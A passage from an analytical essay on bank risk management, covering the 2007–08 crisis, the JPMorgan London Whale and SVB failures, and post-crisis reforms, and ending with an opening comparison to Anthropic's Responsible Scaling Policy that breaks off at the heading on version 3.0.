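### What separated eleven firms

In an early comparison of this kind, the Senior Supervisors Group gave a long questionnaire to eleven large banks and securities firms whose results had differed widely, and met the firms' senior managers in November 2007. The group combined the answers with what its members already knew as supervisors, discussed the findings with the industry in February 2008, and published them without naming the firms.

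By the first half of 2007, senior managers at nearly all the firms were discussing the trouble in the market. Managers at the firms that performed better had started up to a year earlier, when selling or hedging was still fairly cheap. The supervisors found four practices that the better performers tended to share.

The banks that lost less passed information between businesses. Some used default figures from their own consumer lending to decide how many mortgage securities the CDO desk could hold. At weaker firms, staff in one business knew that lending standards were slipping while another business went on buying the loans. None of the firms reported a problem with the independence of its risk function, so independence did not distinguish the two groups. But risk staff at the weaker firms had less contact with the people running the businesses.

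The better firms also valued their securities themselves. They employed people to analyse the mortgages inside a CDO, and when trading dried up, some made the desk sell part of a position to test its price. Others watched for disputes with customers over collateral, which can reveal that a valuation is out of date. The weaker firms kept valuing their super-senior tranches at or near face value. The few firms that had a valuation model for these tranches before the third quarter of 2007 generally avoided large surprises.

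The third practice was charging each business for the cash it might need in a crisis. Some firms stayed out of CDO warehousing because the possible need for cash outweighed the expected return. UBS instead charged its CDO desk the same interest rate as its other businesses.

The better firms measured the same position in several ways, sometimes including its gross size. Several firms had assigned no risk to a trade that combined a bond with insurance against its default, because they assumed the two prices would keep moving together. A report on gross positions would have shown how many of these trades they had.

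### The limits of the comparison

The supervisors warned in their covering letter that the sample was small, that the findings rested on judgement, and that the turmoil was not over. The last limitation was the most serious. When their report came out on 6 March 2008, Lehman had just reported a record annual profit, and the supervisors wrote that all the firms had found enough funding. Ten days later, Bear Stearns agreed to its sale. The supervisors' follow-up report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, concentrated on funding, which they could not fully test in their first comparison.

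Hindsight is another problem, because by November 2007 everyone involved knew which firms had lost money. A manager at a successful firm would probably remember a heated argument as healthy debate, but might remember the same argument as a sign of confusion if the firm had been failing.

Eleven firms are also too few to rule out chance. Suppose five did well and six did badly, and a questionnaire covers thirty practices, each of which a firm has or lacks at random with even odds. On average, about two of the thirty would appear at four or more of the better firms and at no more than two of the worse ones.

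The findings on valuation and funding charges are the most reliable of the four. Supervisors could check whether a firm had a model for valuing super-senior tranches before the summer of 2007, but it is much harder to check how well its executives communicated.

### Goldman Sachs in December 2006

Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a bank that acted early. Its chief financial officer, David Viniar, described what happened to the journalist Joe Nocera for *Risk Mismanagement*, a January 2009 article in the New York Times Magazine. Goldman compared each desk's daily profit or loss with what its risk models implied. In December 2006 the mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The losses were small, but Viniar called a meeting of about fifteen people, including traders and risk managers.

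They spent about three hours reviewing the firm's positions, VaR figures and other models. The traders thought the market would get worse before it got better, and the group decided to "get closer to home", meaning to reduce the firm's exposure.

Ten small losses in a row are weak evidence about the housing market. If a desk normally loses money on 40% of days, and each day is independent, it has about a 1.5% chance of a run of ten losses at some point in a year. A firm with fifty such desks would see a false alarm slightly less than once a year. Since each false alarm leads to only one meeting, holding a meeting after every such run takes very little time. But this works only if the desk records its losses as they happen. A desk that keeps its securities at face value will show no losses on them until somebody revalues them, and it may then report one enormous loss.

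Goldman soon went from reducing its exposure to shorting subprime mortgages. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the firm had a net long position of about $6 billion in subprime mortgages in December 2006. By February 2007 it was about $10 billion short. It then closed much of that short position and built another that reached $13.9 billion in June. Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, denied that the firm had made a massive bet against housing, and said it lost about $1.2 billion on residential mortgages over 2007 and 2008 combined.

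Goldman was managing risk when it reduced its long position, but its short positions were a bet that would have lost money if the market had recovered. It closed the first short position and then built a second, which suggests that it was reacting to events rather than following a settled forecast. So luck probably explains some of the profit, but much less of the decision to stop holding a large long position.

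Goldman also protected itself partly by passing the risk to others. The day after the meeting, Viniar wrote that the firm should "be aggressive distributing things". The subcommittee found that Goldman sold clients CDOs while betting that they would fall, including a $2 billion deal called Hudson in which it took the entire other side. In 2010 it paid $550 million to settle the SEC's case over another CDO, Abacus, and acknowledged that its marketing materials were incomplete. Goldman argued that its clients were sophisticated investors who wanted the exposure. Even if that is right, the sales moved losses to others without reducing the total. The large banks could not all have escaped this way, because there would not have been enough buyers.

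Goldman also benefited from public money. The rescue of AIG paid Goldman in full on its insurance contracts, and Goldman received $10 billion of government capital in October 2008, which it repaid the next year. Its survival in 2008 is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its risk management. Its 2007 results are a better test because they came before the rescues, and that year it earned a record $11.6 billion. The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that daily valuation and a habit of investigating small anomalies gave Goldman several more months to act than UBS had.

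### An index of risk management

Studies of many banks can give better evidence of whether such habits usually help. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) uses data from 1994 to 2009 on 72 American bank holding companies, the listed parent companies of banks. It combines six facts about each company into an index. Four are whether the company has a chief risk officer (CRO), whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee has an independent director with financial experience and whether it meets more often than average.

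The study's main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of days in a year. Companies with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between companies, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk, as well as higher profits and fewer bad loans.

Over the longer period, the same increase was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk in the following year. The average fall on the worst days was 4.7%, so this would reduce it to between about 4.1% and 4.4%. This reduction is useful but tiny compared with the losses that destroyed banks. The sample also excludes most of the famous failures, including Lehman, which was not a bank holding company, and UBS and HBOS, which were foreign.

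Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), an earlier version of the study, reported that companies with strong risk functions held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities. In the later version, this effect shrank and lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of these securities. The study therefore does not establish that a strong risk function kept banks out of the assets that caused the crisis. Keys and colleagues (2009), which the study cites, provides more direct evidence. It found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

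The index also rose through almost all of the boom, and by this measure banks' risk functions were at their strongest when the crisis hit. Only 40% of the companies had a CRO, broadly defined, in 1994, but all of them did by 2008.

### Whom the chief risk officer reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studies American banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. In the larger sample of 372 banks, those with a CRO on the executive board did no better than the others.

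Data on reporting lines covered only 85 banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the chief risk officer reported directly to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at the remaining banks.

These are very large effects, but only seven banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one bank in the first group had done 70 points better for an unrelated reason, the group's average would have risen by ten points. The regression also had sixteen explanatory variables for only 85 banks. The result suggests that reporting lines may matter, but the size of the effect is unreliable.

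Having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, before counting its meetings, and each meeting it held during the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before the bank did better than one with no committee. The cause is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that boards should not take much comfort from a committee that rarely meets.

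Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more financial experts on their boards tended to do worse, though the effect was often not statistically significant. This finding is in tension with the index, where financial experience on the risk committee counts as a strength. Financial experts may be better at spotting bad risks or more comfortable taking them.

### When a chief risk officer may increase risk

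Pernell, Jung and Dobbin reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Ellul and Yerramilli in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). They studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks that appointed a CRO went on to hold more of the new, complex and untested derivatives.

One suggested reason is that chief risk officers wanted to be useful to the business. According to the American Sociological Association, Pernell explained that they came to regard a bank's safety margins as a waste of shareholders' money, and saw derivatives as a way to take risk right up to the permitted limit. The second is that other managers relaxed because, as the University of Toronto summarised the argument, they had less reason to police themselves once a senior executive was responsible for risk.

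HBOS offers some support for the second explanation, since each of its lines of defence could assume that another was judging the loans. But derivative holdings are a poor measure of risk, because a bank can use derivatives to reduce its risk, and a large holding may mainly reflect trades for clients. A bank may also appoint a CRO after deciding to expand in derivatives, in which case the appointment did not cause the expansion.

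### A test from the Dodd-Frank Act

The basic difficulty with all of these studies is that the banks chose their own risk functions. A law that forces some banks to change allows a cleaner test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well.

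*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compares the change in risk at banks that had to create these positions with the change at banks that already had them. Both groups faced the rest of the new regulation, so its effects should largely cancel out. The paper also compares banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

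Neither comparison showed that a risk committee reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that having a CRO increased risk, and the second showed no effect from CROs. Risk fell substantially across the banks after the law, but the new positions do not seem to have caused this.

This is the best evidence on whether requiring the position helps, but it mostly concerns medium-sized banks near the thresholds. No crisis like 2008 occurred in the years after the law, when a CRO might have been most useful. The study also could not measure whether the new officers had any authority, and a bank that created the job only because the law required it may have given them very little.

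Two newer studies found that banks' controls were linked to their performance. *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, by Baugh, Ege and Yust, used data from 2005 to 2017 and found that banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls were later more likely to suffer large losses and less likely to make large gains. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies, found better performance at those whose boards had adopted risk appetite practices, and a link between these practices and tail risk. Neither finding proves causation, because banks with better controls may also be better run in other ways.

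### What chief executives and managers did with their own money

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) studied 95 American banks and found that those whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. If badly designed pay was to blame, those banks should have done better. The result counts against a version of the popular explanation that bankers knew the risks and took them because their pay rewarded short-term profit.

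The banks' chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis. On average they lost at least $30 million on their holdings, and the median loss was more than $5 million. It is hard to explain why they kept their shares if they expected a collapse.

Executives' losses in the crisis are not a complete defence of how banks paid them. Shareholders can gain from a gamble because creditors and taxpayers bear part of the loss if it fails, so a chief executive with a large shareholding has a reason to take it. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) estimates that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Executives can therefore lose a fortune in a collapse and still have made money over the whole period.

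Chief executives may also have been too far from the mortgage desks to know what was wrong. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) therefore studied 400 middle managers in securitisation. It used public records to compare what they did with their own homes with the choices of equity analysts and of lawyers who had no special knowledge of property.

If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold property between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. On average they did neither, and some groups were especially keen to buy second homes or move to more expensive ones. People buy homes for many reasons, and securitisation bonuses made these purchases easier, but anyone who expected house prices to collapse had a good reason to wait.

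This evidence supports the Swiss regulator's view that many people at UBS sincerely believed in what they were doing, though pay may still have shaped those beliefs.

### Banks that understated their risk

Some understatement was harder to excuse. Under the Basel rules, a lower VaR meant a lower capital requirement, and the penalty for too many backtesting exceptions was limited. Suppose a bank's true 99% VaR is $100 million and its returns follow the bell curve. If it reports less, the result is roughly as follows:

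| Reported VaR | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2 or 3 | 3 | $300 million |
| $90 million | 4 or 5 | 3 or 3.4 | $270 million or $306 million |
| $75 million | 10 | 4 | $300 million |
| $50 million | 31 | 4 | $200 million |

Understating risk slightly gains a bank little or nothing once the penalty applies, but a large understatement saves it a third of the capital even at the maximum multiplier, and more before the exceptions accumulate. Supervisors could reject such a model, so the main deterrent was their willingness to do so.

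Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, looked for signs that banks responded to this incentive, using data on 18 large banks from 2002 to 2012. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter, which suggests that it had been reporting too low a VaR. The effect was greater at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress.

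The link between low capital and optimistic risk models may not be deliberate, because a bad market can cause both. The study therefore also used the jumps in the Basel penalty, which change how much a bank gains by under-reporting risk without changing the market it faces. Those results also fitted deliberate under-reporting. But the sample was only eighteen banks, and exceptions, the days when a bank's loss exceeds its model's estimate, are rare.

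Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used much more data. German banks moved their business loans to internal risk models in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older, fixed rules. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed rules, even though the banks held less capital against them.

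The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models. A bank that thought these loans were safer would have had no obvious reason to charge more, which suggests that the people setting prices knew about risks that the regulatory estimates left out. German banks adopted these models only from 2007, so this behavior cannot have caused the crisis, but it shows what banks do when they can lower their own capital requirement and the regulator can't easily check the estimate.

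### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which banks choose to have a strong risk function. A cautious bank may both pay its CRO well and avoid dangerous loans, which would make the CRO look more effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this in banks whose shares had the largest extreme falls in 1998, during the Russian debt crisis. Those banks had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. Aebi and colleagues found that banks which did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007 and 2008, so a bank's attitude to risk seems to last for a long time.

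Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for permanent differences between banks by checking whether a bank's risk fell after its own index rose, and it did. This does not rule out the possibility that a bank became more cautious and changed both its lending and its risk function as a result. They tried to separate the effect of the risk function from that of greater caution statistically, but concede that doing so is very difficult.

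Selection can also work in the other direction. Banks with larger derivatives businesses, and those whose chief executives had more to gain from volatile share prices, scored higher on the index. If risky banks hire more risk staff because they need them, a simple comparison will make risk staff look useless or even harmful, which may explain part of what Pernell and colleagues found.

The studies also measured different things under the same name. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a bank had an officer with "risk" in the title. Ellul and Yerramilli's index gives weight to rank and pay, which are closer to real influence. Counting titles also misses differences in how banks approached risk management. The management scholar Anette Mikes found that some banks' risk functions were enthusiastic about measurement, while others distrusted the numbers and gave senior managers scenarios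 and expert opinion instead. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes CROs who aimed to advise on major decisions and others who wanted to build risk figures into how the bank judged performance.

High pay is probably more a sign of a CRO's influence than a cause of it. A regulator that required banks to pay their CROs more would raise every bank's score without making any chief executive listen to them. Lehman sidelined its prize-winning CRO, so prestige doesn't guarantee influence either.

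The evidence on motives is easier to reconcile, because the studies looked at different people making different judgments. Cheng and colleagues asked whether managers foresaw a nationwide fall in house prices, which had no recent precedent. Behn and colleagues studied routine estimates of the risk of business loans, where a bank has plenty of data on past defaults and knows how much a lower estimate will save it. A bank can sincerely fail to foresee a housing crash and still deliberately understate the risk of its business loans.

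## JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023: tests of the reforms

Requiring banks to appoint a CRO was only one of the changes regulators made after 2008. The table lists the main changes and the failures they addressed.

| Reform | What it does | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory stress tests | The Federal Reserve writes the scenarios and estimates each large bank's losses itself | Lehman left its riskiest assets out of its own tests |
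| Basel III capital rules | Common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, up from 2%, plus a 2.5% buffer | UBS's super-senior tranches required very little capital |
| Liquidity rules | Banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last through 30 days of heavy withdrawals | HBOS and Lehman ran out of cash |
| Expected shortfall | Replaces VaR in the Basel rules for trading | VaR ignored the size of the worst losses |
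| SR 11-7, American guidance on model risk (2011) | Independent experts should challenge and validate a bank's models | AIG's model left out collateral calls |
| Compulsory risk committees and CROs | Larger American banks must have both | HBOS's risk function had no authority |
| Deferred pay | Banks pay part of a bonus years later and can cancel it | Bankers collected bonuses before the losses appeared |
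| Britain's Senior Managers Regime (2016) | A named executive answers for each important area of the bank | Regulators punished only one HBOS board executive |

Most of these reforms try to prevent mistakes, but the capital and liquidity rules help a bank survive them. Stress tests do some of both, since they can expose a dangerous position and help determine how much capital a bank must hold.

### JPMorgan's new VaR model

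JPMorgan came through 2008 with a reputation for excellent risk management. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, and by the end of 2011 it managed about $350 billion of mostly safe bonds. The office also traded credit default swaps, partly to offset losses the bank would suffer if its borrowers defaulted. In 2012 these swaps lost $6.2 billion. A JPMorgan task force and the US Senate subcommittee that had earlier examined Goldman Sachs both investigated the losses. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) summarises their findings.

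The trouble began with an attempt to comply with the reforms. In December 2011 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief financial officer told the office to shrink the swap portfolio, because Basel III would soon require more capital for it. But the traders also had to keep their trading costs low and still be positioned to profit if a company unexpectedly went bankrupt. Bruno Iksil, the senior trader, suggested buying more protection against defaults by risky companies and paying for it by selling protection on safer ones. The portfolio's net size then tripled, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Iksil's positions were so large that other traders called him the "London Whale".

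In January the office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. According to the Senate subcommittee, Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million. On 30 January the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut its measured risk by about half. Like Lehman, JPMorgan raised a limit when the business reached it, but the new model gave the traders much more room than the increase did.

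The office's staff had started work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, because they thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk. The breach then gave them a reason to hurry, and the task force found that they had pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly.

### A spreadsheet that halved volatility

SR 11-7 was nine months old by then, and JPMorgan had the independent review it called for. The reviewers found a serious weakness in the model, which ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and required staff to copy data from one to the next by hand. They approved the model anyway, but said the office should automate the process and fix another significant flaw. After the losses, they discovered that nobody had automated it. The magazine CFO reported that the person who built the model had never built a VaR model before and had too little support.

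In *The Importance of Excel*, Kwak (2013) drew attention to the worst of the errors, which the task force had described in an appendix. To measure volatility, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. Instead it divided by their sum, which is always twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. For example, if a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%.

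For the first quarter of 2012, JPMorgan originally reported a VaR of $67 million for the office. The old method gave $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The spreadsheet error was probably not the only difference between the models. GlobalCapital also reported that both methods gave $60 million for the first quarter of 2011, and an error that simply halved VaR should have lowered the new model's figure for that quarter as well. JPMorgan Chase told investors in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that in May 2012 it had found mistakes in how it implemented the new model and had gone back to the old one.

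### More than 330 breaches

The office had other risk limits besides VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. By mid-April the portfolio exceeded one limit on its sensitivity to credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) by more than 1,000%.

Another model, which JPMorgan had developed for the new capital rules, estimated in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the number as "garbage". The actual loss was almost exactly that large, though this was partly luck, since the model estimated a very unlikely loss and not the expected outcome. Even so, the bank should have investigated such a large figure before rejecting it.

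The office's managers obeyed only one limit, which capped how much the portfolio could lose if every credit spread widened by 10% of its current level. When Ina Drew, the head of the office, learned on 23 March that the portfolio had exceeded this limit, she ordered the traders to stop trading. The limit did not depend on how likely spreads were to widen, so the new VaR model could not loosen it. A cap on the face value of UBS's super-seniors would have had the same advantage. But most of JPMorgan's loss came after Drew's order, because by March the positions were too large to sell quickly and other investors who knew what the bank owned traded against it.

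The traders had also been hiding losses. Dealers quote one price for buying a swap and a higher one for selling it, and many firms value their swaps halfway between the two. As their losses grew, JPMorgan's traders started to use whichever end of the range made the losses look smaller. Both groups responsible for checking these values accepted them. The bank later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. Several banks on the other side of the trades had disputed the values when working out collateral. Such disputes were one of the warning signs that the better-managed firms had watched for in 2007.

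JPMorgan could easily afford the loss. It was 3.4% of the bank's $184 billion of equity, and the bank still earned a record $21.3 billion that year, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). The same loss would have wiped out about a quarter of Lehman's capital. The first newspaper reports about Iksil surprised regulators, who later fined the bank about $1.02 billion.

The rules on pay mattered mostly after the losses. The prospect of losing their bonuses did not stop the traders from hiding losses, and may have given them another reason to do it. JPMorgan later took back pay from those most closely involved and cut Dimon's from $23 million to $11.5 million. The task force said that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". Four years after Lehman failed, the board of the largest American bank was still putting basic arrangements for overseeing risk in place.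 It decided that its risk committee must approve the hiring or firing of the CRO and should receive more systematic reports on limit breaches and new models.

### How Silicon Valley Bank lost money on safe bonds

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. During the technology boom, its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term government and mortgage bonds that were almost certain to be repaid.

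The danger was that interest rates would rise. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5% a year and new bonds start to pay 4%, its market value falls by about 20%. An owner who waits ten years still gets all the money back, but a bank may have to sell sooner if depositors withdraw their money. Accounting rules let SVB record bonds at their original cost if it said it would hold them to maturity. By the end of 2022, those bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, nearly as much as SVB's equity of about $16 billion.

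Banks estimate this risk by recalculating the value of what they own and owe at higher interest rates. Their bonds lose value, but they gain on their deposits because they can keep paying depositors less than the market rate. The longer a bank assumes depositors will stay, the larger its estimated gain.

Suppose a bank has $180 billion of deposits and $200 billion of assets that lose 4% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If rates rise by two points, the assets lose $16 billion. If the bank expects depositors to leave fairly soon, the value of what it owes them might fall by 1% per point, which offsets $3.6 billion and leaves a loss of $12.4 billion. If it holds the same assets but expects depositors to stay much longer, the value of what it owes them might fall by 3% per point, which offsets $10.8 billion and leaves a loss of $5.2 billion.

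SVB had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, just as rates were rising, it changed its model to assume that depositors would stay longer. This lowered the measured risk and brought the bank back within its limit. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure called the new assumptions counterintuitive, because higher rates give depositors more reason to move their money. During the same period, SVB removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose further.

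SVB's CRO stepped down that same month, and the bank went about eight months without one. The vacancy was a serious lapse, especially as American rules required a bank of SVB's size to have a CRO. But it doesn't explain how SVB got into trouble, because the bank had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a CRO. A CRO might still have objected to the new assumptions or insisted on keeping the hedges. The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, so frequent meetings weren't enough to prevent the failure.

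### The supervisors and the run

The Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed SVB's directors and managers, but it also criticised its own supervisors. They had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and they did not do enough to make it fix the problems they found. SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors spent months preparing an enforcement agreement that they never completed. They also planned to lower SVB's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

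On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. Its customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Deposit insurance covered only the first $250,000 in each account, and about 94% of SVB's deposits were above that limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. SVB's collapse was then the second-largest bank failure in American history, as Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* noted.

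The review also blamed a loosening of the rules. A 2018 law and the regulations that followed in 2019 had exempted all but the biggest banks from the strictest requirements, and the review said supervisors had become less assertive, as KQED reported. Michael Barr, who led the review, had a reason to stress this, because the changes were overseen by his predecessor as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, a post Barr took over in July 2022. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, called the conclusions about supervisors' attitudes the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous.

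American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* argued that inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases were the real third cause, after the failings of managers and supervisors. Higher rates did cause the losses on the bonds, but every American bank faced the same increases and very few failed.

The effect of the looser rules is harder to judge. According to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review said that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient. The stress tests would probably not have helped much, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed a deep recession with falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. This was the weakness in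 Haldane's proposal for common scenarios, which can miss the main risk a particular bank faces.

A realistic liquidity rule also could not have covered withdrawals of $142 billion, about four-fifths of SVB's deposits, in two days. The international rule assumes that ordinary companies withdraw at most 40% of their uninsured deposits in a month. The rule might have helped earlier by making SVB hold more cash and fewer long-term bonds.

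### Preventing losses and absorbing them

JPMorgan survived and SVB failed because much less of JPMorgan was exposed to its mistake. JPMorgan's swaps were a sideline at a bank that earned about $20 billion a year, whereas SVB had put a large part of its balance sheet into one bet on interest rates. Capital doesn't explain the difference, because the two banks had almost the same amount relative to their size. JPMorgan's equity was about 8% of its assets in 2011, and SVB's was nearly 8% at the end of 2022. Lehman's had been less than 4%.

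JPMorgan's capital covered the loss even though the VaR model, the model review, most of the limits and the checks on valuation had all failed. Capital's major advantage over most preventive controls is that it can absorb a loss whatever the cause, including causes nobody thought of. But the loss must be smaller than the capital, so a bank still needs a way to stop a single mistake from growing too large. The simplest limits are probably best for this, because they don't rely on the same models as the other controls.

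Capital also depends to some extent on measurement. SVB met its capital requirements, which did not count the fall in value of the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, but its depositors took that loss into account. Even a bank with plenty of capital by the official measure can suffer a run. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank subject to the full international rules for the largest banks, suffered one the same month.

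When SVB failed, the government protected all its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. It initially estimated that this would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, which the fund recovered through a special charge on other banks. Other banks therefore absorbed the losses that SVB's shareholders and bondholders could not. Proposals to make AI developers hold something like bank capital face a harder version of this problem, because money cannot undo some of the harms AI could cause.

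### What regulators relaxed in 2025 and 2026

After SVB failed, Barr promised stricter regulation and supervision, as Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) described. Since 2025, regulators have mostly relaxed both.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two federal bank regulators withdrew SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it and keeps many of its principles. Reviewers should still have the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. But the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

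The case for the change is that banks differ, and supervisors shouldn't make them spend as much effort on a minor model as on an important one. JPMorgan's experience also shows that a bank can complete a formal review and still use a bad model. But its reviewers had found the problem with the spreadsheets. They lacked a way to make the investment office fix it, and the threat of criticism from supervisors could have helped them.

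The new guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it used statistical methods, even though its most famous error was in the arithmetic. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these without the detailed official advice they have for older, better-understood models.

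Other changes affected capital, stress tests and pay:

- In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and asking for comments on the scenarios before each test. This would let outsiders find errors, but banks could also look for risks that the models miss.
- In November 2025 American regulators lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banks, which compares capital with total assets without adjusting for risk. It is a crude measure, but a bank can't meet it by changing a risk model.
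- In October 2025 British regulators cut the time that senior bankers must wait for their full bonuses from as long as eight years to four. They had already abolished the cap on bonuses in 2023.

American regulators had also not adopted expected shortfall by the end of 2025, although they had proposed it in 2023.

### Whether banks became safer

The clearest improvement is in capital. At the largest American banks, common equity rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by the end of 2016. A bank with twice the capital can survive twice the loss, provided it does not also take more risk or understate the risk it has.

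In *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures* (2016), Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers used market prices to test whether large banks had become safer. If the banks had become much safer, their share prices should have become less volatile and insuring their debt should have cost less. Sarin and Summers found little sign of this, and by some measures, risk appeared to have risen. One explanation they offered is that the banks' businesses had become less profitable and so less valuable, which left the banks with less equity to absorb losses than their accounts showed.

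Market prices are an imperfect guide to bank risk, because investors badly underestimated that risk before 2007. If investors then became more realistic, banks would look riskier even if their actual risk had not changed. Investors may also have become less confident that governments would rescue a failing bank, which would make its debt more expensive to insure even if the bank were safer.

The evidence on particular reforms is thinner. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no sign that compulsory risk committees or CROs reduced risk. The economic collapse of 2020 was a poor test of the capital rules. The large banks came through it without a crisis, but governments and central banks supported households, companies and markets on an enormous scale, so the banks avoided most of the losses that such a deep recession would normally cause.

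## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: limits a company sets and rewrites itself

Regulators write the capital and liquidity rules for banks, but frontier AI developers mostly write their own limits. However, California, New York and the European Union have started to require them to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which appeared in September 2023, was the first of these frameworks, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times. It publishes a list of changes, so outsiders can follow its limits much more closely than they could follow Lehman's.

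### The first versions

In the policy's first versions, each capability threshold required a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. It described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

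Under a footnote in the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then press the American government to regulate. The commitment to pause therefore already depended on what competitors did more than a year before Anthropic dropped it.

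Version 2.0 also relaxed the testing rules. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company began scheduling full assessments every six months instead of every three and stopped requiring a sixfold margin between its models and a threshold. Anthropic said that frequent tests had crowded out better ones, and that the science could not yet show how large the margin should be. The Basel Committee, by contrast, responded to similar uncertainty about the precision of banks' models by adding a margin, multiplying VaR by three.

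### What version 3.0 changed

The largest revision came in February 2026.
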